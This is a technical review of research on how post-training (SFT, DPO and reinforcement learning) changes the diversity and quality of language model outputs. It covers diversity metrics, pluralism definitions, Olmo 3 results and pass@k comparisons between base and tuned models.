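Wang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by plotting diversity and average quality on separate axes instead of combining them into one number. Each point represents a model at particular settings. Raising the temperature increases diversity and lowers quality, so a model's points at several temperatures form a curve. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing a base model and a tuned model at one shared temperature, which may suit one of them better.

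Two numbers summarise the curves: coverage, the area under a method's curve, and dominance, the share of the Pareto frontier that the method supplies. The frontier is the set of points at which no method offers more diversity without losing quality. The team found no single measure adequate for open-ended text, so they repeated the analysis for all 22 pairings of 11 diversity scores with 2 quality scores.

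They needed curves because their method has an adjustable threshold. At each word boundary, a rule decides whether the base model or its tuned counterpart writes the next piece of text, and the threshold sets how often the base model is chosen. With the best rule, they report a 21.3% improvement over the strongest alternatives that also require no retraining, on a measure that combines diversity and quality.

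Plotting quality against diversity still counts failures as diversity. Suppose a model gives one good answer five times and then five unrelated failures. Its ten outputs fall into six groups, and their average quality is 0.5 if good answers count as 1 and failures as 0. Another model might give six different answers over ten outputs, all with a quality of 0.5. Both models sit at the same point on the plot, but only the second has offered more than one usable idea. A curve can show whether a base model at a low temperature is more or less diverse than a tuned model at equal average quality, but not whether the variety lies in the good outputs or the bad ones.

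### Precision and recall against a reference

Another approach compares a model's outputs with a collection of acceptable reference texts, usually written by people. In practice, an encoder turns every text into a vector, and the researcher draws a small region around each one, for example as far as its third-nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of outputs that land inside the region of some reference text, and recall is the share of reference texts that land inside the region of some output.

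Suppose that a reference collection contains 20 distinct good answers to the prompt in the ten-sample example, and that every valid output matches one of them. Model A has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 4/20, or 0.20, while Model B has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.25. Precision corresponds to the success rate, and recall corresponds to the variety. Like the count of distinct valid outputs, recall depends on the number of samples. If A keeps finding new answers as more samples are drawn, it will overtake B on recall while its precision stays at 0.4.

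Recall can show that a model leaves out a whole kind of answer that people give. Scores without a reference, such as pairwise distance, cannot show this, even when the model's valid answers differ widely from each other. The reference also decides what counts as acceptable, which can complicate the comparison with base models. If the reference is ordinary web text, a base model that replies to a story prompt with a page about guesthouses may count as precise, because the web has many such pages. If it is a collection of prize-winning stories, an original story in an unusual form may count as a failure. A fair comparison needs a reference of good answers to the same prompt, with enough of them to cover the ways an answer can be good.

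### What each score is good for

The table gives the scores of the two imaginary models, and the practical question that each score answers.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid outputs ÷ samples drawn | 0.40 | 0.50 | How many usable ideas will a fixed number of samples yield? |
| Pairwise distance among valid outputs | 1.00 | 0.72 | How likely are two usable outputs to differ? |
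| Quality × quality × dissimilarity | 0.13 | 0.58 | How likely are two unsorted samples to be both usable and different? |
| Vendi Score of valid outputs | 4.0 | 3.7 | How many equally common kinds of output would give this much variety? |

Dividing the total price of the samples by the number of distinct valid outputs gives the cost of each one. Model A needs 2.5 samples per distinct valid output and Model B needs two, so B is cheaper if their samples cost the same. If A's samples cost a quarter less, A is cheaper. Shypula and colleagues make a similar comparison by dividing the number of distinct valid outputs by the number of parameters in the model, a rough proxy for the compute used. On their programming tasks, smaller models were consistently more efficient at 32 samples per prompt. This measure is useful for someone generating synthetic training data, who should compute it at the number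 of samples they intend to draw.

How much a failure matters also depends on who has to find it. A test suite can discard a broken program with almost no effort, but an editor may have to read six bad stories to find four good ones. The weighted score for prose suits a product that shows a user two or three unfiltered drafts. Someone who needs one correct answer and does not care about variety can use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct.

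Pairwise distance among valid outputs, $D_c$, and the Vendi Score of valid outputs all measure the range of usable ideas, as does recall if a good reference exists. They are suited to testing whether post-training has narrowed the range of a model's valid outputs. The number of valid outputs should be reported with them, because a model that gives only two valid answers in a thousand attempts has a pairwise distance of 1.00 if those answers differ.

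## What kind of content does tuning remove?

Scores that count only acceptable outputs still treat each output as one item, whether it makes one point or ten. This works for programs, but an answer to a question about cold remedies can be one line about ibuprofen or a page of advice. A model that writes the page every time will look uniform across samples even though each sample makes many points. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this explains much of the diversity that tuned models seem to lose on open-ended questions. They think tuning drops unhelpful content and gathers the useful content into single, longer answers.

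### Five answers to each question

The team used two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. A yes or no would technically answer them, but a good answer usually adds context. LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as why parrots can talk or how to manage time better. The team hand-picked these from a larger collection, keeping only questions with several valid answers and leaving out coding, rewriting and summarising tasks.

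The main comparison is between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and Llama 2 Chat, the version tuned from it. Both received the same plain prompt, with the question under one heading and an empty space for the answer under another. The study also includes the base model with URIAL, a fixed prompt containing a few questions with good answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, another tuned model. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.5, which is low enough to suppress some of a base model's variety and some of its failures.

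GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and depth. To measure similarity, the team reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of two answers:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one answer contains only "paracetamol", "rest" and "fluids", and another only "paracetamol", "rest" and "steam", they share two of four stems, for a score of 0.5. Self-similarity is the average score over the ten possible pairs of five answers, so a higher figure means less diversity.

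| Model | ConflictingQA: helpfulness | Self-similarity | Words | LIMA-OE: helpfulness | Self-similarity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base with URIAL | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 98 | 4.90 | 0.36 | 355 |

Llama 2 Chat's answers are about twice as similar to one another as the base model's on the disputed questions, and three times as similar on the open-ended ones. They are also much more helpful and several times longer. The study thus reproduces the usual finding, but it also examines what the base model's answers contain that the tuned model's leave out.

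### Dropping unhelpful answers

For each Llama 2 Chat answer, Lake and colleagues drew five base model answers to the same question and measured how much of each was missing from the Chat answer. They used the word-stem overlap described above, and they also asked GPT-4 to judge how much of the information in the base answer was not in the Chat answer and to ignore relevance, factuality and tone. GPT-4 separately rated how helpful each base answer was.

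On LIMA-OE, the base answers with the most content missing from the Chat answer tended to be the least helpful, while helpful base answers contained mostly the same information as the Chat answer. The team concludes that the tuned model "does not lose much high-quality information". They support this with plots but do not report what percentage of the lost diversity was unhelpful content.

The word-overlap measure is weak evidence for this conclusion because it depends heavily on length. If a base answer has 20 distinct stems and all of them appear in a Chat answer with 150, the overlap is only 20/150, or 0.13, although the Chat answer omits none of them. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the base model answered in five words that Pluto is not a planet, and Llama 2 Chat reached the same conclusion in several paragraphs. The overlap between the two answers is 0.02. Very short answers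 are also likely to get low helpfulness ratings, so some link between low overlap and low helpfulness would appear even if tuning removed no content. The conclusion rests mainly on GPT-4's judgement of missing information, which avoids this problem.

Five samples also provide little evidence about rare content. If a base model gives a useful but unusual answer once in 20 attempts, a set of five will contain it only 23% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that tuning keeps the base model's common useful answers than that it keeps the rare ones. A helpfulness rating may also undervalue brief answers that take an unpopular view, which are among the answers people worry about losing.

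### Putting several answers into one

Lake and colleagues illustrate aggregation with the question of what medicine to take for a cold. Of five base model answers, one recommends acetaminophen or ibuprofen, another recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, and a third warns against antibiotics unless there is a bacterial infection. The fourth is a fragment of structured data, like those in web pages, that lists two drugs with doses, and the fifth is mostly about how drugs are classified. The tuned model's single answer lists five kinds of medicine, including pain relievers and antihistamines, then five other measures, including fluids and rest, and ends with a note that antibiotics don't work on colds. It contains nearly everything useful in the five base answers and leaves out the data fragment.

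For a broader test, the team had GPT-4 label the stance of all five answers to each ConflictingQA question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", with "other" covering answers that were off topic or did not address the question. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of Llama 2 Chat's were "both". The team again shows these results as a chart rather than as percentages.

They then measured how much the stance varied across the five answers to a question, using entropy:

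$$H = -\sum_{s} p_s \ln p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the five answers with stance $s$. Five identical stances score 0, a split of four to one scores 0.50, and a split of three to two scores 0.67. Llama 2 Chat's answers were much more consistent than the base model's. Lower entropy doesn't by itself show a loss of viewpoints, because five answers that each give both sides score 0, just as five "yes" answers do. Four "yes" answers and one off-topic answer score 0.50, so this measure also counts failures as variety. The stance labels are needed to tell whether a consistent model is balanced or one-sided.

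### Is it only length?

Longer answers have room for more points, so the tuned model's better coverage may reflect its extra words. Five base answers to a ConflictingQA question total about 185 words, while a single Llama 2 Chat answer averages 412. On LIMA-OE, the coverage test compares base answers averaging 149 words with Chat answers averaging 552. A fairer test would shorten the Chat answers or compare the same number of words from each model, but Lake and colleagues did neither.

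Length does not explain everything, however. A 412-word answer could argue for one side throughout, but most of Llama 2 Chat's answers did not. Length may explain the base model's one-sidedness, because 37 words leave little room for both sides of a dispute.

Length also does not explain the greater similarity among tuned answers, at least on disputed questions. The study's appendix covers a second pair of models, Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version. On ConflictingQA, the base model with URIAL averaged 186 words and a self-similarity of 0.24, while the tuned model averaged 178 words and 0.35. The gap was much smaller on LIMA-OE, where the base model with URIAL averaged 249 words and 0.27, and the tuned model 392 words and 0.29. When the example answers in the prompt came from the tuned model, the base model's self-similarity was 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's. The gap therefore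 depends on the questions, even within one pair of models and one study.

Length can also distort the comparison in the other direction. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that representing a long text as a single embedding can blur differences in meaning, so embedding distance, like the plain n-gram ratio, may penalise tuned models for writing more. The paper also reports that fine-tuned models maintain their information density over longer answers, which suggests that the extra words are not just padding. But it measures density from the model's own probabilities, which cannot show how many separate views an answer contains.

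### Does tuning add anything?

Lake and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether tuned models give answers that the base model could not. They gave the Llama 2 base model examples of the tuned model's answers, along with a short summary of the tuned model's answer to the question at hand. Of five base answers, the one closest to the tuned answer had an average word overlap with it of 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA. The tuned model's answers overlapped with one another by 0.34 and 0.36 on the same datasets. Lake and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning amplifies a useful part of what the base model already produces and does not extend it.

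This comparison favours the base model in two ways. The summary contains much of the answer, and the team compares the best of five base answers with the average pair of tuned answers. With no summary, but with examples chosen for their similarity to the new question, the best overlap was 0.28 on LIMA-OE and 0.27 on ConflictingQA. With the plain prompt it was 0.17 and 0.11. The result shows that a base model can write something close to the tuned answer when told what to include, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do so unaided.

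### Two kinds of pluralism

Lake and colleagues describe the change as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed both terms in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which sets out ways in which an AI system might reflect people's differing values. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues widen it to mean the set $W(x)$ of all reasonable answers to a question $x$, where an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to the question covers the whole set:

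$$M(x) = W(x)$$

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer. For a chosen population $G$, such as the adults of one country, the model should be as likely to give any answer $y$ as a member of that population would be:

$$P_M(y\mid x) = P_G(y\mid x)$$

Suppose 70% of a population would say yes to a question and 30% would say no. An Overton-pluralistic model presents both views in every answer. A distributionally pluralistic model answers yes in about 70 samples out of 100 and no in about 30.

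Lake and colleagues use the second term more loosely, for the ability to produce varied information across samples, which they measure by word overlap. By the original definition, a base model that answers yes half the time has varied answers but does not represent this population. Much of a base model's variety could be similarly unrepresentative, since a self-similarity score does not compare its answers with a population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who claims pluralism should say whose judgements define success.

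Sorensen and colleagues' original definition of Overton pluralism applies to sets of responses as well as single ones, so five one-sided answers could together be Overton-pluralistic if they covered every reasonable view. They also suggest drawing many samples from a model and then training it to write a synthesis of them, which is close to what Lake and colleagues believe ordinary tuning already does.

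Giving both sides is not always an improvement. ConflictingQA includes the question of whether dinosaurs were on Noah's Ark, and an answer giving both sides equal weight would count as "both" in the stance analysis. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly defined Overton window can lead to false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support each view has.

### Who can use one long answer?

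Someone who asks one question and reads one answer is usually better off with the tuned model's longer, aggregated answer. With a base model, that reader would see only one of the five samples, possibly the data fragment, so variety across samples is of almost no use to them.

It is less clear whether such an answer represents the views it mentions. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,208 people in the United States and 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight tuned models represented their perspective. The study grouped participants by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average, compared with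 the 17% that an answer satisfying only one group per question would have covered.

The "both" label in the stance analysis requires much less than covering every viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. They describe a hypothetical answer that represents only supporters of stricter laws and people with a mixed position. It would score 0.33 for covering two of the six viewpoints, but a judge asked only whether it gave both sides might well accept it.

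When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it, the score rose to 0.69. The models' answers together therefore represented more people than any single answer did, although they were not repeated samples from one model. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether five base answers would do better than one tuned answer.

Stories are harder to aggregate, because a model can list five plots in one reply, but a list of plot summaries does not replace five full stories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared Harry Potter fan fiction by five instruction-tuned models with passages by human fans. Of the model passages, 97% were near something a person had written (a form of precision), but they covered only 47% of the human passages (a form of recall). A second human sample of the same size covered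 89%. The study examined one model more closely and found that the human passages it missed were more likely to have characters from outside the Harry Potter universe or fragmentary prose. The study did not test base models either, so tuning may not be the cause, but the result shows that a model can write acceptable stories and still miss about half of what people write.

Simulating a population is the clearest case in which aggregation doesn't help. A researcher who wants 100 simulated replies to a survey cannot use 100 essays that each explain both sides. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models with real survey answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and answers from the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after it. For Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance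 also rose in nearly all their other comparisons. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could not make up for the loss by covering several views in one answer. Lake and colleagues say they did not study this kind of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 models and found that the Think version's diversity fell most on questions about values and contested claims, including a 78% drop on PRISM. They attribute these losses to training data that came from only two teacher models. The score compares samples with one another, so it would also fall if every answer set out the same range of views. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking each answer's stance.

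Which model gives more ideas over repeated samples depends on whether we count answers or remedies. In the cold example, at least three of the five base answers give different, usable advice, so the base model scores at least 3/5 on distinct valid outputs per sample. If the tuned model repeated the same list five times, it would score 1/5. But that list contains ten remedies, about twice as many as the base model's usable answers contain as printed, so the tuned model would lead over the first five samples if we counted remedies. After that, its total would grow only if later lists contained new remedies, while further base samples might keep adding them.

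## Does variety also shrink among the correct outputs?

A computer can check a maths answer or a program, so a researcher can automatically discard a base model's failures and see whether the remaining outputs still vary more than a tuned model's. Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison on Olmo 3 and found that the tuned models' correct outputs were also more alike, by an amount that depended heavily on the task.

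### Three routes from one base model

The team studied 13 checkpoints (saved versions) with 7 billion parameters each. One is the Olmo 3 base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of post-training. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. It is trained first with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning that uses a variant of GRPO, checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but answers directly, and its SFT data comes from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions that differ in their rewards or length of training.

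Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. The tasks cover summarising, programming, reasoning, following instructions, writing stories and answering questions about values. The next table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
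|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the pattern to the training data. Two teacher models supply a narrow range of answers, so Think loses most of its variety as soon as it imitates them. The Instruct line begins its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. This is decent evidence that data matters, but Instruct's data also differs in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning traces, so the breadth of its sources may not be the whole explanation.

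RL-Zero keeps its variety but is much less accurate than Think. Its six versions solve between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K word problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A method that hardly changes the base model's outputs will keep their mistakes along with their variety.

### Splitting the loss

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. Three are sets of maths problems: GSM8K, algebra and geometry. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems, and IFEval consists of instructions with checkable constraints on the form of the answer. On these tasks the team could compare $D_a$, the embedding distance over all 16 outputs, with $D_c$, the distance over the correct ones only. The share of the lost diversity that is narrowing among correct outputs is

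$$\text{narrowing share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

and the remainder comes from removing errors. The team puts the narrowing share at 83.4% on IFEval, 57–64% on the maths problems, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

Their appendix gives the underlying distances, so a reader can redo the division. The table does this for the final Instruct model.

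| Task | Base, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, all outputs | Instruct, correct only | Narrowing share, recalculated | Narrowing share, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
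| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the recalculated shares are close to the reported ones or a little higher, except on MBPP. There the paper reports 38%, but the table gives 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model. Removing errors accounts for exactly 38% in the Instruct model, so the paper may have swapped the two shares.

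A measure designed for code also supports the higher figure. The team compared the syntax trees of correct MBPP programs and found an average distance between two programs of 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. But on HumanEval, the distances were 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think. Shypula and colleagues similarly found that valid programs repeated one another more after preference tuning than after SFT alone.

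On GSM8K, narrowing accounts for 65% of the diversity loss, but the amount is small. It is 0.061 of a total loss of 0.094, on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 1. Correct solutions to a school maths problem resemble one another whichever model writes them. The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct kinds of output, is also low for every model. The base model scores about 1.7 across the roughly 8.5 correct answers it gives in 16 attempts. The tuned models score between 1.3 and 1.6, with about 15 correct answers for Think and nearer 13 for Instruct.

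IFEval has the highest share and also the weakest filter. An instruction there might ask for a poem without commas, and a program can check for commas but not whether the text is a poem. Off-topic outputs from the base model can therefore pass and count as variety among correct answers, so some of the 83.4% may come from failures that the checker missed.

The size of the narrowing also depends on which checkpoint one compares with the base. After DPO, the Instruct model's correct GSM8K answers were as varied as the base model's (a distance of 0.137 against 0.135), although it got 77% of its samples right and the base model 52%. The reinforcement learning stage then nearly halved the distance, to 0.074, while accuracy rose to only 80%. The team attributes this to the reward for right answers, which concentrates probability on the dominant way of reaching them. Most of the gain in accuracy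 therefore came without any narrowing, which a single number for "post-training" would not show.

The scores for Think models may understate their variety. The team strips out the reasoning and compares only the final answers, whereas a base model's working is part of its output. This method would count two Think samples as alike even if they reached the same short answer by different routes. The Instruct model has no separate reasoning to strip, so it allows a cleaner comparison with the base model.

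### Unequal prompts and unequal counts

Because $D_c$ requires at least two correct outputs on a prompt, the averages for base and tuned models cover different prompts, and this alone can make one model look more diverse. Suppose that, for both models, correct answers to easy problems are 0.1 apart and correct answers to hard problems are 0.3 apart. If the base model solves only the easy half of the problems and the tuned model solves all of them, the base model scores 0.1 and the tuned model 0.2. The tuned model looks twice as varied, although the two are equally varied on every problem that both can solve.

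Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct, gives a rough idea of how serious this is. A prompt needs at least two correct outputs to enter the average, so pass@16 is an upper limit on the share of prompts that do. On GSM8K all the models score between 94% and 97%, so the prompts averaged for each model could overlap almost completely. The base and Instruct models score 54.0% and 53.2% on MBPP, 75.6% and 81.2% on algebra, 50.3% and 63.3% on geometry, and 74.1% and 89.3% on IFEval.

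On HumanEval the figures are 14.0% and 98.2%. The base model's average therefore covers at most 23 of the 164 problems, while the Instruct model's may cover as many as 161. The base model's few successes are probably on the easiest problems, whose solutions can vary the least. If so, a comparison on the same problems would show a narrowing of more than 10%.

The HumanEval figures for the base model also contradict each other. The filtered diversity table lists 18% of its samples as correct, while the code quality table gives a single-sample success rate of 1.6% and a pass@16 of 14.0%. An average success rate can't exceed the chance of at least one success, so the two tables can't describe the same samples graded in the same way. The score is also unstable when few programs are correct. Two RL-Zero versions, trained on maths and code rewards, both get about 3% of their HumanEval samples right,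 but their $D_c$ values are 0.089 and 0.180. The finding of almost no narrowing on HumanEval is therefore the least secure of the six.

Having fewer correct answers lowers a model's Vendi Score but not its embedding distance. If every pair of correct answers had a similarity of 0.865, the base model's average on GSM8K, eight answers would have a Vendi Score of 1.8 and fifteen would have 2.0. The base model's Vendi Score on GSM8K is 1.7 and Think's is 1.3, and this gap would probably be wider if the base model had as many correct answers as Think.

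The appendix doesn't correct for either problem. It could have, for example, averaged only over prompts where both models have a $D_c$ and drawn the same number of correct outputs from each. The GSM8K result would probably hold after these corrections, since the overlap in prompts is high and the difference in counts works against the base model. The two models' similar coverage gives the MBPP result some support, although models with equal percentages may have solved different problems.

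On some tasks, apparent narrowing could also come from overlap between training and test data, because a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it. Runs of 13 words shared with the Instruct SFT data covered 30% of the HumanEval text, and runs shared with the Think SFT data covered 10–15% of the algebra and geometry text. The overlap for GSM8K and MBPP was at most 1.3%, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation there.

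### What more samples buy

Majority voting takes the most common final answer among several samples. On GSM8K it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%, and the RL-Zero models' by between 22 and 26 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues consider the Think model's small gain a practical drawback of narrowing, since 16 nearly identical answers carry hardly more information than one.

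Part of the contrast comes from the models' different starting accuracies, since Think could gain at most seven points. Even with a vote over 16 samples, the base model was about 13 points less accurate than a single Think answer, so using Think once is the better and less expensive way to solve a GSM8K problem.

The variety of the correct answers also can't directly determine how much voting helps, because all correct answers to a maths problem count as the same vote, however differently they explain it. Voting helps when a model makes occasional mistakes on problems it can usually solve, and when those mistakes lead to different wrong numbers. A model with a 56% chance of solving each problem has the same accuracy as one that always solves 56% of the problems and never solves the rest. With voting, the first would solve nearly every problem and the second would still solve only 56%, whether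 their correct answers were varied or identical.

Comparing models with equal accuracy removes the difference in starting points. On the algebra problems, the RL-Zero version trained on maths and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both score about 49%. The first has a $D_c$ of 0.119 and gains 15 points from voting, while the second has 0.055 and gains 7. This fits the team's claim that models with more varied correct outputs benefit more from sampling, but it may only mean that the first model's successes and failures are spread more evenly over the problems. The Think model was also not trained to answer with its reasoning suppressed.

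Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the majority answer was less accurate than the first answer for every model. The team says that narrowing amplifies the error when the most common answer is wrong. But the base model lost 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 for Instruct and 1.7 for Think, so a wider spread of outputs did little to protect it.

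### A story has no answer key

The team could not compute $D_c$ for stories, because no program can mark a story as correct. Instead, they measured diversity over all outputs and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the tuned models' stories with the base model's. Embedding distance fell by 63% for both Think and Instruct, but both models' stories won more than 97% of the comparisons.

A win rate this high suggests that many of the base stories were poor, but each comparison only ranks two stories. A base story can lose to a polished one and still be worth reading, so the win rate doesn't show how much of the 63% a quality filter would remove. After SFT alone, the Instruct model had already lost 49% of the base model's variety and won 93% of the comparisons. DPO and reinforcement learning removed another 13 points of variety and added about four points to the win rate, so the later losses came with much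 smaller gains in quality, at least by this judge's standard. RL-Zero kept about all of the variety and won about half of its comparisons.

### Solved problems instead of varied text

Another way to look for lost variety is to ask which problems a model can solve at all, given enough attempts. Researchers can do this with pass@k at large values of $k$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. They drew $n$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated pass@k for each problem as

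$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. If four of 16 samples are correct, 495 of the 1,820 possible sets of four contain only failures, so pass@4 is 0.73.

An off-topic page, a crash and a wrong number all add nothing to pass@k, so a base model can't raise its score by failing in more ways. Pass@k also doesn't measure variety among the correct samples, because one correct solution counts as much as 128 different ones. It measures the range of problems a model can solve, so it captures a different kind of narrowing from $D_c$.

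A base model can score lower than a tuned model at small $k$ and higher at large $k$. Suppose there are two problems. The base model solves each of them 20% of the time, and the tuned model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. At $k=1$ the base model scores 0.20 and the tuned model 0.45. At $k=4$ the base model scores 0.59, while the tuned model can't exceed 0.50 at any $k$.

Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed in this way. Their maths experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tuned models won at $k=1$, and the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version at $k=128$. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, two other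 tuned models began with a lead of nearly 30% and lost it as $k$ grew. (The programming experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so "base" there means only the model before reinforcement learning.)

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, which could inflate these results. The team therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME24 problems, the base model had one for five of six and the tuned model for four of six. Guessing seems to affect both models about equally, at least in these small samples.

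The tuned model had also stopped solving some problems entirely. Of the 30 AIME24 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On Minerva, reinforcement learning increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

### How large is the base model's lead?

The team's training runs give a weaker result than its main claim that base models consistently overtake tuned ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and by the same model after increasing amounts of GRPO.

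| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the tuned model was slightly behind the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 samples and slightly ahead on MATH500. The team also trained the same base model with five other algorithms. At 256 samples, all six tuned models were ahead on MATH500, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. On Omni-MATH, three were ahead and three behind, all within 2.1 points of the base model. These gaps are small next to the gain at one sample, where GRPO raised accuracy on Omni-MATH from 10.2% to 25.1%. The evidence for a real loss comes from longer training, which lowered accuracy on Omni-MATH by another 4.4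 points at 256 samples while raising it by 3.2 points at one sample.

Low randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty did not help. With a small penalty, the model had a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced the diversity of summaries. Yue and colleagues did raise pass@128 somewhat by drawing 32 samples per prompt during training instead of eight.

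Dang and colleagues (2025) had earlier also reported that pass@k falls during reinforcement learning. According to Yue and colleagues, that work used one small model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and did not examine how the tuned model related to its base model, so it is evidence that pass@k declines during training, but not that the base model scores higher than the tuned one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also found that SFT and reinforcement learning can lower pass@k, because the samples converge on a single line of reasoning. Averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@k across several maths datasets, whereas changing the temperature or stopping training early improved one but worsened the other. Models may therefore be able to gain accuracy without losing variety.

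Other studies did not find the decline. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1, and where they fell, pass@1 had usually fallen too. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their starting models up to $k=16$, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank as $k$ grew. At least some of that work started from an instruction-tuned model, so its "base" may not be a base model in the sense used here.

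Both studies stop at 16 samples or fewer, and Yue and colleagues place the crossing at tens or hundreds of samples, so these results can all be true. Whether the crossing matters depends on whether someone can generate and check a hundred attempts.

The Olmo 3 results at $k=16$ fit this reading. The final Think and Instruct models scored higher than the base model on algebra, geometry, HumanEval and IFEval, and about the same on GSM8K. On MBPP the base model scored 54.0%, between Instruct at 53.2% and Think at 58.0%. The base model had a clear lead only on TruthfulQA, where it scored 28.5% and both tuned models scored below 20%.

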